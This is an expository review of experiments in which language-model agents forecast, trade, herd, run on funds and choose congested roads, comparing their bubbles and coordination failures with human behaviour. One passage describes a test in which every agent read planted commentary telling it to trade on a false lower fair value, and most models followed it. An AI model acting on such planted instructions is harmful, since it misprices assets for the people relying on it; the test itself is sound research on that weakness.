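In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) used a trading experiment that often produces large bubbles among people. Each trader started with four shares and 100 units of cash. A share paid 0.4 or 1 per period with equal probability, cash earned 5%, and the experimenters bought back every share for 14 after 30 periods. The average payment was 0.7, so the fundamental value was 0.7 / 0.05 = 14 throughout. Each market had 20 traders, all copies of one model. The table shows how far the price typically was from 14, measured as the square root of the average squared distance.

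| Traders | Typical distance from 14 |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.8 |
| Mistral Large | 2.4 |
| Grok-2 | 4.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 |
| People | 20.7 |

Even with the worst model, the price strayed only about a quarter as far from 14 as it did with people. The models still made mistakes. Grok-2 produced a small bubble and a crash, and GPT-3.5 produced a price that kept rising. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, the price fell well below 14, even though anyone who bought at that price could expect to earn more than the interest on cash.

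Henning and colleagues also ran three markets with four copies of each model. The price stayed near 14 in two of them, and in the third a bubble formed that was smaller than people usually produce. The average final wealth of each model's copies was between 669 and 690. An agent that never traded could have expected about 674, so there was little mispricing to exploit.

Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 forecast prices in the two markets that differ only in the sign of the feedback, and told the models which market they were in. Like people, both models extended trends under positive feedback and ignored them under negative feedback. Under negative feedback, the price took 10 to 15 periods to settle with GPT-4 and about 25 with GPT-3.5, but usually fewer than ten with people. Under positive feedback, the price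 quickly settled slightly above 60 with GPT-4, but with GPT-3.5 it swung widely and trends took much longer to reverse than with people.

Copies of one model also made more similar forecasts than people did, so averaging their forecasts removes less of the error. One of the long price rises among GPT-3.5 agents ended more or less by accident, without any of them noticing that the asset was overpriced. One agent wrote that the price would rise further but gave a forecast 2.5 lower than its previous one. The price stopped rising, and the other agents gradually began to predict a fall.

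### Fifteen models in one forecasting market

*Machine Spirits*, by Saxena and colleagues, is the most direct test of whether adaptive agents steady a market. It repeated the 2008 forecasting experiment in which five of six human groups produced bubbles. Six agents forecast for 50 periods with the same information as the human participants, and the fundamental value was again 60. In the first set of markets, all six agents were copies of one model.

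| What happened | Models |
|---|---|
| A bubble in every run | o3, o3-mini, OLMO-Think, Qwen3-14B |
| A bubble in 40% of runs | Qwen3-32B |
| No bubble, but mostly biased forecasts | Gemma, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o Mini, OLMO-Instruct, Qwen2.5, R1-Llama, R1-Qwen |
| A price at or very near 60 | Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-3-Flash, GPT-5 Mini |

A biased forecaster's errors follow a pattern, so the forecaster could have corrected them. GPT-4o Mini, for example, kept the price 26% too high on average.

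Human bubbles took about 16 periods to peak and then about three to halve. Qwen3-14B matched people best on most other measures, but its bubbles peaked in about seven periods and took nearly nine to halve.

The models that formed bubbles were mostly of middling ability. Saxena and colleagues scored each model's ability on three tests of mathematics, science and programming. In a separate test of how boldly the models extrapolated, they showed every model the same gently rising prices and recorded how high it expected them to go. Weak models that extrapolated cautiously formed no bubbles. Models of middling ability formed bubbles if they extrapolated boldly enough. The strongest models mostly predicted 60, however boldly they had extrapolated in the separate test.

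The price equation helps explain why a bubble takes some skill. The average forecast has to be 312 to hold the price at 300. A model that forecasts a continued rise of 4 points a period can't sustain a bubble that high, but one that fits a curve or forecasts steady percentage growth can. Such methods appeared more often in the models' written reasons in runs with bubbles.

Qwen3-14B allows a clean test of how reasoning affects bubbles, because users can switch off the reasoning it writes before answering. Bubbles formed in all 20 runs with reasoning and in none of the 40 without it. When Saxena and colleagues left reasoning off but told the model to consider curves and growth rates, bubbles formed in 52% of runs. More reasoning therefore made this model's markets less stable, even though the most capable models were the most stable. A little more ability may help an agent extend a trend before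 the agent can, or will, question it.

### Six different models together

Saxena and colleagues then put six models into one market: two that always formed bubbles on their own (Qwen3-14B and OLMO-Think), two that were biased but formed none (R1-Llama and Gemma), and two that stayed near 60 (Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini). They ran this market 50 times.

| Result | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Bubble, with large swings mainly in the first 25 periods | 30% |
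| Bubble, with large swings mainly in the last 25 periods | 12% |
| Bubble, with large swings in both halves | 10% |
| No bubble, but some instability | 18% |
| No bubble, and a calm price | 30% |

A bubble formed in about half the runs, although only two of the six models form one alone. Those two could hardly have caused the bubbles by themselves, so the steadier models must have contributed. If the other four had kept predicting 60, the two models' predictions would have had to be more than three times as far from 60 as the last price just to stop the price from falling back. If only Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini had kept predicting 60, the price could not have risen much above 650, but it went well beyond that.

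Someone who knew exactly which six models were in the market could therefore predict a bubble only about as well as by tossing a coin. A bubble could still form after a calm first half. Making the models' answers less random didn't make the outcome much more predictable, since a bubble formed in 11 of 20 runs at the lowest setting. Some mixes were more predictable, though, and a bubble formed every time when five of the six agents were copies of Qwen3-14B.

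### One capable forecaster among five trend followers

In those markets with five copies of Qwen3-14B, the sixth agent was either Gemini-3-Flash or GPT-5 Mini. Both first predicted 60, earned little, and switched to following the trend, which is broadly what the switching model of Brock and Hommes predicts. Gusella and Vicario (2025), in *Generative Agents and Expectations*, found something similar with real prices when they had a language model choose between fundamentalist and trend-following strategies for the American stock market from 1990 to 2020. Its choices broadly matched earlier estimates for real investors. But the model may have learned about those years in training, so this is weaker evidence of adaptation than a switch in a new market.

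The two models switched in different ways. GPT-5 Mini first mixed the fundamental value with the trend, and later relied on the trend alone. Gemini-3-Flash quickly began to predict what the other agents would forecast, and based its own forecasts on those predictions.

| Sixth agent | Periods to reach the peak | Periods for the price to halve | Sixth agent's points per period | Average for the other five |
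|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another Qwen3-14B | 6.6 | 8.6 | – | – |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 6.1 | 5.9 | 535.5 | 387.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 9.2 | 9.2 | 320.1 | 405.8 |

Saxena and colleagues conclude that Gemini-3-Flash amplified volatility and GPT-5 Mini dampened it. That conclusion is fair if volatility means how sharply the price moves. But Gemini-3-Flash's bubbles ended sooner, while GPT-5 Mini's rose more slowly and lasted slightly longer than those of six Qwen3-14B agents. Someone worried mainly about how long an asset stays overpriced might prefer the market with Gemini-3-Flash.

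The earnings are more troubling, because an owner choosing between the two models on earnings would pick Gemini-3-Flash, which made the price swing more sharply. It earned more than the trend followers around it, while GPT-5 Mini earned less than they did. This is the opposite of what Friedman expected, which was that losses would drive out destabilizing speculators.

Neither model prevented the bubble. An agent that always predicted 60 would have limited the price to about 806 instead of 955, but it would have earned nothing during the bubble.

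### How far this test can be trusted

The scoring rule is the biggest limitation. As in the human forecasting experiments, the agents earned points only for accuracy and could not trade, so abandoning 60 was the right response to their instructions. The experiment therefore shows that these models adapt to a crowd, but it does not test whether they would trade against one.

Gemini-3-Flash may also have earned more partly because it already knew how the market worked. Its written reasons sometimes referred to the price equation, which nobody had given it. When Saxena and colleagues showed it the instructions, it could identify the original study and its main result. However, it did not simply copy the bubbles from that study, and it guessed their height wrongly. GPT-5 Mini could also identify the study, but its forecasts showed no sign that it used this knowledge.

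The evidence about capable models also comes from only two models, each tested in the same market with the same five other agents. The difference in their earnings was statistically clear, but the models differ in many ways, so we can't conclude that reasoning about others caused the sharper swings. Both are small by the standards of late 2026, and much stronger models are available. A stronger model would probably predict Qwen3-14B's forecasts more accurately and so earn more, but it is harder to guess whether it would also destabilize the price.

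### Traders who knew the value and still overpaid

Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, had language models trade in almost the same market that Henning and colleagues used. They tested 14 models, with 20 copies of a single model in each market. Each market ran for 20 periods after three practice rounds, and they told the models explicitly that a share was always worth exactly 14.

On average, prices still rose above 14 and later came back down. The differences between models were enormous. DeepSeek V3 kept the price almost exactly at 14, while GPT-4o Mini typically missed by 10.3. Newer versions of a model were often better, though not always:

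| Model family | Older version's typical distance from 14 | Newer version's typical distance from 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B (3.1, then 3.3) | 10.7 | 0.2 |
| Gemini Flash (2.0, then 2.5 Lite) | 7.0 | 0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet (3.5, then 3.7) | 4.3 | 5.2 |

Ouyang and Sui found that the agents showed several habits already documented in human investors. They were more likely to sell shares that had gained value since purchase. They also extrapolated from recent price changes. After a 10% rise in the latest period, they expected the return over the next ten periods to be four to six percentage points higher. The agents usually acted on their forecasts, which human investors often fail to do, so their mistaken forecasts had more effect on the price.

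The agents also wrote down their plans and the lessons they had learned. Ouyang and Sui had another language model score these notes for 20 ideas from research on bubbles. When the price was above 14, the notes more often described buying an overpriced share in order to resell it, as Abreu and Brunnermeier's arbitrageurs do when they stay in a bubble. This suggests at least some agents knew the share was overpriced and bought it anyway. But an agent can only write about overpricing when the share is overpriced, so some of the difference is automatic. Ouyang and Sui also counted any price above 14 as a bubble, even 15.

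Ouyang and Sui also ran markets that mixed two models, with 12 copies of each. Mispricing was often between the levels the two models produced alone, so the steadier model helped. In some pairs, however, mispricing was about as bad as with the more bubble-prone model alone.

### How instructions change the result

Ouyang and Sui next gave all the traders in a market an extra instruction that encouraged or discouraged one way of thinking. The table appears to show average prices. Without an extra instruction, the figure was 17.0.

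| Way of thinking | Encouraged | Discouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Buying an overpriced share to resell it | 22.0 | 15.4 |
| Following recent price movements | 22.3 | 15.4 |
| Believing that a new era justifies high prices | 22.5 | 14.9 |
| Disliking losses more than valuing gains | 14.1 | 16.8 |

Encouraging the first three more than doubled the overpricing, and discouraging them removed at least half of it. Encouraging a strong dislike of losses removed almost all of it. Economists usually call this dislike a bias, so making a trader less rational can reduce overpricing. Most of the 20 attempts to discourage a way of thinking had no clear effect.

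Ouyang and Sui suggest that regulators could require steadying instructions in commercial trading agents. Every trader in their experiment received the same instruction, but a firm whose rivals were profiting from a bubble would have a reason to remove the instruction from its own agents, so the rule would need enforcement.

Instructions may also work less well outside this market. In *Extrapolation and Miscalibration in LLM Stock Return Forecasts*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) gave language models the past returns of real stocks. The models' forecasts extrapolated trends too strongly, even though individual stocks' returns tend to reverse, and changing the instructions did little to correct this.

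In other experiments, the instructions assign each agent a role. Lopez-Lira (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, simulated a stock market with value investors, trend followers, market makers and others, each defined by a sentence or two of instructions. The agents kept to their roles even when this lost them money, and did not pursue profit unless told to. An agent told to follow trends may therefore keep buying even if it can recognize a bubble.

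This makes it hard to say how long overpricing lasts in such markets. Lopez-Lira finds both bubbles and prices that adjust too little, depending on which agents take part. In one setup, the price starts at 56, twice the fundamental value of 28, and the agents are two ordinary investors, two optimists and two market makers. In an example involving a speculator, the price dropped from 56 to 28 in the first round and then stayed at 28 or 29. More optimists with enough cash could presumably keep the price high for longer, but that would reflect the experimenter's choice of agents more than how language models behave.

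Lopez-Lira also let agents post messages. Two "influencers" talked up a share worth 28, four herd followers repeated the message and bought, and the price reached 30.80. The influencers then called the share overvalued, and it fell. The herd followers had ignored a contrarian's warning that the price was too high. The two value investors profited by selling near the peak, which also limited the rise. The 2025 survey *Integrating Large Language Models in Financial Investments and Market Analysis* reports that a larger simulation of this kind, TwinMarket, produced booms, crashes and mood swings that spread through rumors on a social network.

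### Why the studies disagree

The choice of model explains much, but not all, of the disagreement. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o missed the fundamental value by less than 1 in the market of Henning and colleagues, but by 4.3 and 5.3 in the nearly identical one of Ouyang and Sui. Ouyang and Sui gave the models more explicit information about the value, so a lack of information can't explain the larger errors. The two experiments also differed in the wording of the instructions, the practice rounds and the length of the market, and any of these might matter. A bank that tested a trading agent with one set of instructions should therefore be cautious about relying on the result if the instructions change.

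Researchers also use the word "bubble" for very different events. Saxena and colleagues count a price as a bubble only if it is at least five times fundamental value, which would be 70 in the trading market. Even with the worst model that Ouyang and Sui tested, the price was typically only 10.7 away from fundamental value, about half the gap that Henning and colleagues measured among people. That model's traders behaved like people in some ways but caused a much milder bubble than people did.

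The task affects how far prices can rise. In the forecasting market, only the cap of 1,000 stops the agents from predicting ever higher prices. In the trading market, the agents start with only enough cash to buy every share at an average price of 25, and they know that each share will be worth exactly 14 at the end. These limits can't be the whole explanation, because people in the same trading market overpaid far more.

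The other agents' behavior matters just as much. Saxena and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wang, Xu and Zhang in which recent reasoning models behaved as fundamentalists, which agrees with the results from their own markets of identical strong models. If six agents all predict 60, the price is 60 and each earns the maximum, so none can gain by changing its prediction. A model's good behavior among copies of itself is therefore poor evidence of how it will behave among trend followers.

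Letting a model reason for longer has had mixed effects. It created bubbles with Qwen3-14B, but Ouyang and Sui cite a 2026 study by Cartea and colleagues in which more reasoning reduced speculation without eliminating it.

### Agents that have seen a crash

People often trade more sensibly after experiencing several laboratory bubbles, at least if the market stays the same. These experiments only partly test whether language models do too. Ouyang and Sui had their agents review three practice rounds and write rules for themselves, and bubbles still formed with some models. But three rounds are too few to contain a typical boom and crash.

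In the market of Saxena and colleagues, agents could see all past prices, including any crash earlier in the same run, yet some of the mixed markets had one bubble after another. It made little difference whether Qwen3-14B could see none, two or four of its own earlier replies. With GPT-4, by contrast, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that prices settled when the agents could see at least three earlier replies, but not when they could see only one. A longer memory of its own reasoning may therefore help a model settle on a steady forecast without helping it avoid bubbles.

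A better test would let agents keep their notes from one market to the next, as human participants keep their memories. The notes might not lead them to predict 60. People paid to forecast prices in repeated markets produced bubbles as large in their third market as in their first, and the bubbles came earlier. In a market that rewards accurate forecasts, an agent that remembers a bubble has good reason to expect another.

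The behavior of o3 fits this. When asked, it could name the original experiment and describe its result, and its forecasts sometimes referred to "previous experiments". It still formed a bubble in all six runs.

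## Experiments on herding, runs and shared errors among AI investors

Several things could make AI investors all sell on the same day. They might copy one another, or each might expect the others to sell and try to sell first. They might also act independently and still reach the same conclusion, because they reason in the same way from the same information. A remedy for one of these causes may not work for another.

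### Copying others

Hansen and Lee reran a herding experiment published in 2009 by Cipriani and Guarino, who had used 32 finance professionals in London as the traders. An asset is worth either 0 or 100. Eight traders take turns to buy one unit, sell one unit or do nothing. Each trader sees all earlier trades and a private signal that is right 70% of the time. A computerized market maker adjusts the price after every trade.

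In one version, the market maker assumes that every trader has a signal, so two purchases raise the price from 50 to 84. A third trader who gets a bad signal would value the asset at 70 and should sell. Traders in this version always do best by acting on their own signals. In the other version, the market maker assumes that most trades are random, so two purchases raise the price only to 58. Herding can be profitable in this version because a trader who knows that the buyers probably had signals would value the asset at about 69 even after getting a bad signal, and should buy.

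Hansen and Lee put four language models from 2024 and 2025 in the traders' role. Like the professionals, the models had to specify what they would do after a good signal and after a bad one.

| Decision | People, price responds strongly | Models, price responds strongly | People, price responds weakly | Models, price responds weakly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy on a good signal and sell on a bad one | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% |
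| Act on one signal and stay out on the other | 20% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Make the same trade whatever the signal (a cascade) | 19% | 9% | 12% | 0% |
| Stay out whatever the signal | 12% | 0% | 17% | 0% |

The models clearly herded less than the professionals, partly because they made a mistake. In nearly two thirds of their written reasons, they valued the asset using only their own signal and ignored what the earlier trades revealed. In one case, four traders in a row had sold and the price had dropped to 15.52. A model with a bad signal bought, reasoning that a 30% chance of 100 was worth 30. All of the models' cascades went against the crowd like this. In the version where herding could be profitable, the models never herded, although it would have been the best choice in 37% of their decisions.

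Hansen and Lee also ran a version in which they told the models whenever following the herd was best, to imitate the tuning that a financial firm would probably do. Where herding could be profitable, the models now herded in 47% of decisions, and their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15. So an owner who wants higher returns may make the models less independent. A real firm would not know when herding was best, though, and one of the four models never herded despite the advice.

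The same numbers show how profitable herding can destabilize a price. If the asset is worthless, there is still about a 9% chance that the first two traders buy it. The next three should then buy regardless of their signals, so their trades carry no information. The market maker can't tell that these trades are uninformative, and raises the price from 58 to 69. Only then is the price high enough for a trader with a bad signal to sell. Hansen and Lee add that such movements can reverse quickly when real news arrives, and that many trades in the same direction can strain a market's ability to absorb them.

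Other experiments find more copying. *Fin-Bias* (2026) compared models' investment ratings with those of human analysts. When the text included the analyst's rating, many models agreed with it more than 90% of the time on average. But commercial models typically agreed 85% to 90% of the time without seeing it, so they had less room to change. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) studied models that chose items from a shared catalog after seeing how often earlier agents had recommended each one.

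The price doesn't explain the difference, because Hansen and Lee's models kept to their own signals more than 99% of the time even when the price was fixed and following the crowd cost nothing extra. When a private signal has a stated accuracy, a model has a simple calculation to do. Models may be easier to sway when the question is a matter of judgment.

### Running because others might run

Danielsson and Uthemann conclude from a model that AI makes crises faster and more severe. In the model, investors decide at the same time whether to run or stay, so they can't copy each other. A crisis happens if the share who run exceeds what the financial system can withstand. Running earns nothing. Staying costs c, and it brings in b if there is no crisis.

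Suppose staying always costs an investor 1 (c) and brings in 2 (b) if the system survives. At the tipping point, an investor treats every share of others running, from zero to 100%, as equally likely. If the system can withstand the loss of half its investors, this investor expects it to survive half the time, so staying earns nothing on average, the same as running. The tipping point is therefore c/b, or 0.5, and only systems weaker than this suffer a run.

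More accurate information doesn't move this point, but it makes investors' behavior change more sharply around it. If investors' estimates of the system's strength are off by up to 0.1, 40% of them run when the true strength is 0.52 and 60% run when it is 0.48. If the estimates are off by at most 0.01, nobody runs at 0.52 and everybody runs at 0.48.

Speed does move the tipping point. Danielsson and Uthemann assume that AI investors who try to get out always succeed, while people succeed only with probability p. If μ is the share of investors that are AI, then

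tipping point = (c / b) × ((1 − μ) × p + μ)

With p at 0.6, the tipping point is 0.3 if all investors are people, 0.4 if half are AI, and 0.5 if all are AI. A system that could withstand the loss of 45% of its investors would be safe in the first two cases but not the third.

Investors who rely mostly on the same public information are also prone to runs. Everyone staying and everyone running can both be stable outcomes, and public news can tip investors from one to the other. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest that central banks commit in advance to automatic emergency lending, since investors who know that this lending will limit how far prices fall have less reason to run.

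This argument treats AI as a rational agent that maximizes its payoff. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, tested how two actual kinds of AI behave in a similar situation. A fund has 50 investors, and 30 of them must decide whether to redeem their shares now or stay. Redeeming pays 1. The fund has to sell 1.25 of assets to raise each 1 it pays out, so redemptions hurt those who stay:

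payoff from staying = 2 × strength × (50 − 1.25 × redemptions) / (50 − redemptions)

If the fund's strength is below 0.5, redeeming is always better. Above about 0.77, staying is better even if all 29 others redeem. In between, the better choice depends on what the others do. At 0.6, for example, staying pays 1.20 if nobody else redeems and 0.79 if everybody else does.

The first kind of investor was a Q-learning agent. When payoffs followed the formula exactly, these agents behaved sensibly, all redeeming when the fund's strength was below about 0.56 and all staying when it was higher.

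Anand and colleagues then added a risk of default without changing the average payoff. At a strength of 0.8, the fund now paid its full return 80% of the time and nothing otherwise. Staying was still clearly better on average, but the Q-learners all redeemed. They typically redeemed at strengths below about 0.85.

The explanation is known as the hot stove effect. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a summary by the same team, illustrates it with Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. Suppose an agent has correctly learned that staying in a fund with a strength of 0.8 is worth 1.6. Each default cuts this estimate by 10%, so five in a row bring it down to 0.94. Redeeming, which always pays 1, now looks better, so the agent redeems. From then on, it sees what staying would have paid, and can correct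 its estimate, only through its increasingly rare random choices. The chance of five defaults in a row is only about 1 in 3,000, but training lasted 500,000 rounds.

Agents who redeem also lower the payoff for those who stay. Once the other 29 redeem, staying in this fund pays only 1.05 on average, so a single default can be enough to drive out the last investor. Unlucky losses had a similarly lasting effect on the speculators in Dou and colleagues' study, who gave up on large orders and so traded less, but in this fund such losses lead to a run.

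Anand and colleagues looked for ways to weaken the effect and found that slower learning only postponed the run. Smaller losses helped more. When a default still paid 0.75 instead of nothing, with the average payoff unchanged, the agents no longer ran from funds in which staying was always the better choice. More random experimentation throughout training should also help, but Anand and colleagues consider this unrealistic because experiments cost money.

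The second kind of investor was a language model, DeepSeek's R1, which received a description of the fund and made a single decision. The risk of default had almost no effect on that decision, because the model calculated the average payoff. It never ran from a fund with a strength above 0.77.

Between 0.5 and 0.77, the 30 copies split, although they had identical instructions and a setting meant to minimize randomness. According to their written reasoning, some stayed because they expected the others to settle on the outcome that was best for everyone. Others redeemed because they were preparing for the worst or treated both choices as equally likely. The copies did the arithmetic correctly, but the problem has two reasonable solutions and the instructions favored neither.

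A split is milder than the full run that Danielsson and Uthemann's theory might suggest. At a strength of 0.6, staying is still better than leaving as long as fewer than 20 others redeem. But the split does make the outcome hard to predict.

Private signals made the models more predictable. Anand and colleagues gave each copy its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the fund's strength and told it how the estimates worked. Every copy whose reasoning they analyzed assumed that the others would redeem if their estimates fell below some cutoff, and the copies switched between redeeming and staying at about the level theory predicts. Copies still acted differently when their estimates fell on different sides of the cutoff. At a strength of 0.55, for example, 16 redeemed and 14 stayed.

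The models had to decide without seeing what anyone else did, so the experiment doesn't show how they would respond in a real run, where investors watch others leave and can change their minds. Wording also affected the results, with fewer copies redeeming when the instructions didn't mention funds or money.

### Reaching the same conclusion from the same input

Models can make the same mistake without reacting to one another. When Hansen and Lee used a red signal for good news and a green one for bad news, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision backward, even though the instructions explained the colors. A market full of its copies would have moved in the wrong direction without any herding. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unaffected.

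Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured how alike different models are. They gave seven models the same 64 market situations and recorded how much each would buy or sell. They then removed the part of each decision explained by the gap between price and fundamental value. The residual reflects responses to things like recent trends and analysts' opinions.

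As with forecasting errors, independent residuals largely cancel out in a big market and correlated ones do not. Let v be the variance of one trader's residual, ρ the average correlation between two traders' residuals, and N the number of traders. The variance of the average residual adds up N variances of v and N × (N − 1) covariances of ρv, then divides by N²:

variance of the average = ρv + (1 − ρ)v / N

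As more traders join, the second term shrinks toward zero, but the first, which Ross and colleagues call the risk floor, stays the same. They measured v at 0.021 and the floor at 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48.

| Number of traders | Variance at the measured correlation | Variance if traders were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0210 | 0.0210 |
| 2 | 0.0155 | 0.0105 |
| 10 | 0.0111 | 0.0021 |
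| 100 | 0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0100 | 0.0000 |

A million such traders are therefore only about as diverse as two independent ones. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a similar result from a prediction market, in which ten language-model forecasters were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

Pairs of more capable models had more strongly correlated residuals. Coming from the same company made no significant difference, so buying models from several companies may provide less variety than it seems to. This evidence is only suggestive, because the 21 pairs are drawn from just seven models and overlap heavily.

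Better models also don't necessarily raise the risk floor, because they may have smaller residuals. If the correlation rose from 0.4 to 0.6 while the variance of each residual fell from 0.030 to 0.015, the floor would drop from 0.012 to 0.009.

Correlation helps when the shared conclusion is right. Ross and colleagues simulated a market in which an asset's value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. As language models replaced more of the traders who bought and sold at random, the price followed the value more closely. The models identified the same mispricing, and their trades together pushed the price toward the asset's value.

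The benefit disappeared when all the models read the same misleading commentary. In every round, eight messages claimed that the displayed fair value was 25% to 30% too high and told the models to trade on a lower figure. In a market of only language models, the price was then five to seven times further from the true value than with random traders alone. Only 42% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's orders moved the price toward the true value, compared with 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 68% for a Gemini Flash model. With neutral commentary, all of the three models' orders had moved the price toward the true value.

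This is a harsh test because every message gave the models the same instructions, but a false story that spreads through every news feed could have a similar effect. In the neutral test, the price became more accurate but also more volatile as the share of language models rose.

### What reduces synchronized selling

If AI investors are too similar, the obvious remedy is to use more kinds of model. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) tested this in a simulation of automated wealth management, using the correlation that Ross and colleagues measured. The simulated agents follow fixed rules, rather than using language models, to form views about 20 stocks, choose a portfolio for each client and limit its risk. When the agents managed 5% of the market, their trading pushed the whole market down by about 1.4% in the worst 1% of five-day periods.

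| Change | Effect on the worst declines |
|---|---|
| Ten equally popular AI providers instead of one dominant provider | None |
| A large amount of random noise in each agent's views | 12% larger |
| Trades spread over five days | 24% smaller |
| A limit on the agents' combined daily trading during heavy selling | 35% smaller |
| Different risk settings for different agents | 52% smaller |
| The last three changes together | 63% smaller |

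Using more providers didn't help because the agents' stock picks mostly move money from one stock to another. An agent buys shares in one company and sells those of another, which hardly affects the market as a whole. The market-wide selling comes from automatic risk rules. Some agents cut their holdings when volatility rises, and some halve them after a 15% loss. When many agents have similar rules, they sell together regardless of their stock picks.

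Varying the settings works better for rules that respond to volatility, because all the agents see the same volatility, while spreading out the sales works better for rules that respond to losses. The combined package had no measurable cost for clients.

Speed made the problem worse here too. Kohli compared these agents with an older kind of automated adviser that had the same views but reviewed each client only once a month, on staggered days. The new agents' worst declines were about one and a half to two times as large as the older advisers'.

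Having more providers does limit the damage if one of them fails. When Kohli made the dominant provider's models wrongly pessimistic, the market fell by about 1.05%, compared with only 0.19% when the same error affected one of ten equal providers. When the false information reached every provider, the market fell by about 1.2% whether it had a dominant provider or ten equal ones, so variety among providers does not protect against an error they all share.

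Kohli also replayed past crises with the agents added. If they had managed 10% of the market, they would have deepened the sudden crash of 2020 by almost 9 percentage points. In the replay of the longer 2008 decline, the same rules led them to sell early and buy back before the bottom, which made the lowest point slightly less severe.

The finding that extra providers don't reduce market-wide selling depends partly on how the agents form their views. If real advisers often told clients to leave the stock market altogether, a dominant provider would matter more. The simulated agents also never learn that their own sales are moving the price, and the market contains no traders who could anticipate those sales. Kohli notes that such traders might buy from the agents and soften the fall, or sell ahead of them and deepen it, as Brunnermeier and Pedersen's predatory traders do.

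## Experiments outside markets: crowding and the copying of bad behavior

In most of the markets above, a trader can profit by moving with the crowd. In congestion games, such as choosing between two roads, agents have a reason to spread out, though in theory they may still fail to. Researchers have tested whether language models spread out in these games.

### Scarce and ample capacity

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), seven small language models competed for a resource, such as a wireless channel, that could serve between one and six of them at a time. In each round, each agent either tried to use the resource or held back, much like customers in the El Farol bar problem. The agents that tried won the round unless there were too many of them, in which case the system overloaded and those that held back won.

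Each model only predicted how many agents would try in the next round, based on the numbers from recent rounds. A program that knew the capacity turned the prediction into a probability that there would be room. Some agents tended to act on their model's prediction and others to do the opposite. In the versions with learning, agents adjusted this tendency in small random steps.

Johnson compared these agents with seven that chose at random, each trying to use the system with a probability equal to the capacity divided by seven. When the capacity was below about half the number of agents, the random agents overloaded the system least often. Groups of different models that learned overloaded it much more often, and groups of identical models that learned did so most often. When capacity was ample, the different models that learned almost never overloaded the system, whereas the random agents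 would overload a capacity of five in 36% of rounds.

The reversal happens because agents with similar tendencies act together, typically as two opposing groups of three and one loner. A group of three overloads a capacity of one or two but fits easily into a capacity of five. In the most elaborate version, agents could also sense these groups and join them, which kept any one group from growing too large. In a test with 15 agents, this reduced overload by 12 percentage points when capacity was scarce and increased it by 9 points when capacity was ample.

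With a capacity of one, this version overloaded in 91.5% of rounds, yet the agents that followed their model's prediction won 84.2% of rounds. Agents win an overloaded round by holding back, so at least nine tenths of these agents' wins must have come from correctly predicting the crowd and staying off the channel, which they hardly ever used.

The models were tiny, with at most 410 million parameters, and Johnson's program imposed the learning and grouping rules. The coin-tossers started with odds that already matched the capacity. The experiment is therefore better evidence about correlated choices than about the effects of intelligence.

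Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, let larger commercial models choose for themselves and told them the capacity. With four agents and a capacity of two, the system overloaded in 72.5% of rounds with larger models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in 53.8% with smaller models. Coin-tossing would give 31%, but that is a demanding benchmark because the scoring gives selfish players a reason to try more than half the time. In the equilibrium where all four randomize in the same way, each would try 65% of the time and the system would overload in 57% of rounds. The smaller models were close to this rate, and the larger ones were clearly worse.

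However, the comparison between large and small models is weak because the runs also differed in the personalities their instructions gave the agents, and personality had a large effect. When three agents shared a capacity of one, cautious agents overloaded it in 25% of rounds and optimistic agents in 89%.

### A forecast that kept a road jammed

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini choose between two identical roads every day for 60 days. A trip took 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of drivers on that road, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute trip. Each agent could see its own last five trips. The researchers varied what else the agents read each morning.

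| Daily message | Average trip | Typical pattern |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes | Almost everyone switched roads every day |
| Yesterday's travel time on each road | 71 minutes | Smaller swings |
| A tip naming the road that was less crowded yesterday | 64 minutes | Close to an even split |
| The tip and a warning | 95 minutes | About 96% stayed on the same road |

The warning was a forecast that many drivers would see the same tip and switch, which might congest the recommended road. The agents apparently expected others to switch, and stayed where they were. The recommended road remained almost empty, so the next day's message recommended it again.

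The agents did not learn to switch roads after repeated slow trips. With 47 drivers on one road and three on the other, a trip on the crowded road takes 95 minutes, and a driver could cut it to 26 by switching if no one else did. In groups of 20, agents switched after only 3% of slow trips, and the few that reached the empty road almost always went back the next day. Ezaki and colleagues continued the 50-agent runs to day 100, and the crowding persisted in all of them. This result fits the view that adaptive agents stop bad dynamics less well than a market bubble does, because here the shared mistake lengthened the agents' trips from the start.

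The result depended on the model and how much it reasoned. With Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the warning lengthened trips by only 3 to 5 minutes. When GPT-5.4 mini reasoned before answering, the average trip under the warning fell from 92 minutes to between 70 and 75. But GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, jammed one road at its default reasoning setting even without the warning. The instructions also told all agents to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged them to second-guess the warning.

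People handled the same warning well, averaging 62 minutes in groups of 20 whether they read travel times or the tip and warning. Some consistently followed the tip and others consistently avoided it, which may be why the roads stayed balanced.

Ezaki and colleagues then put people and agents on the same roads with the tip and warning:

| Agents among 20 drivers | Average trip, everyone | Average trip, people | Average trip, agents |
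|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61 minutes | 61 minutes | 61 minutes |
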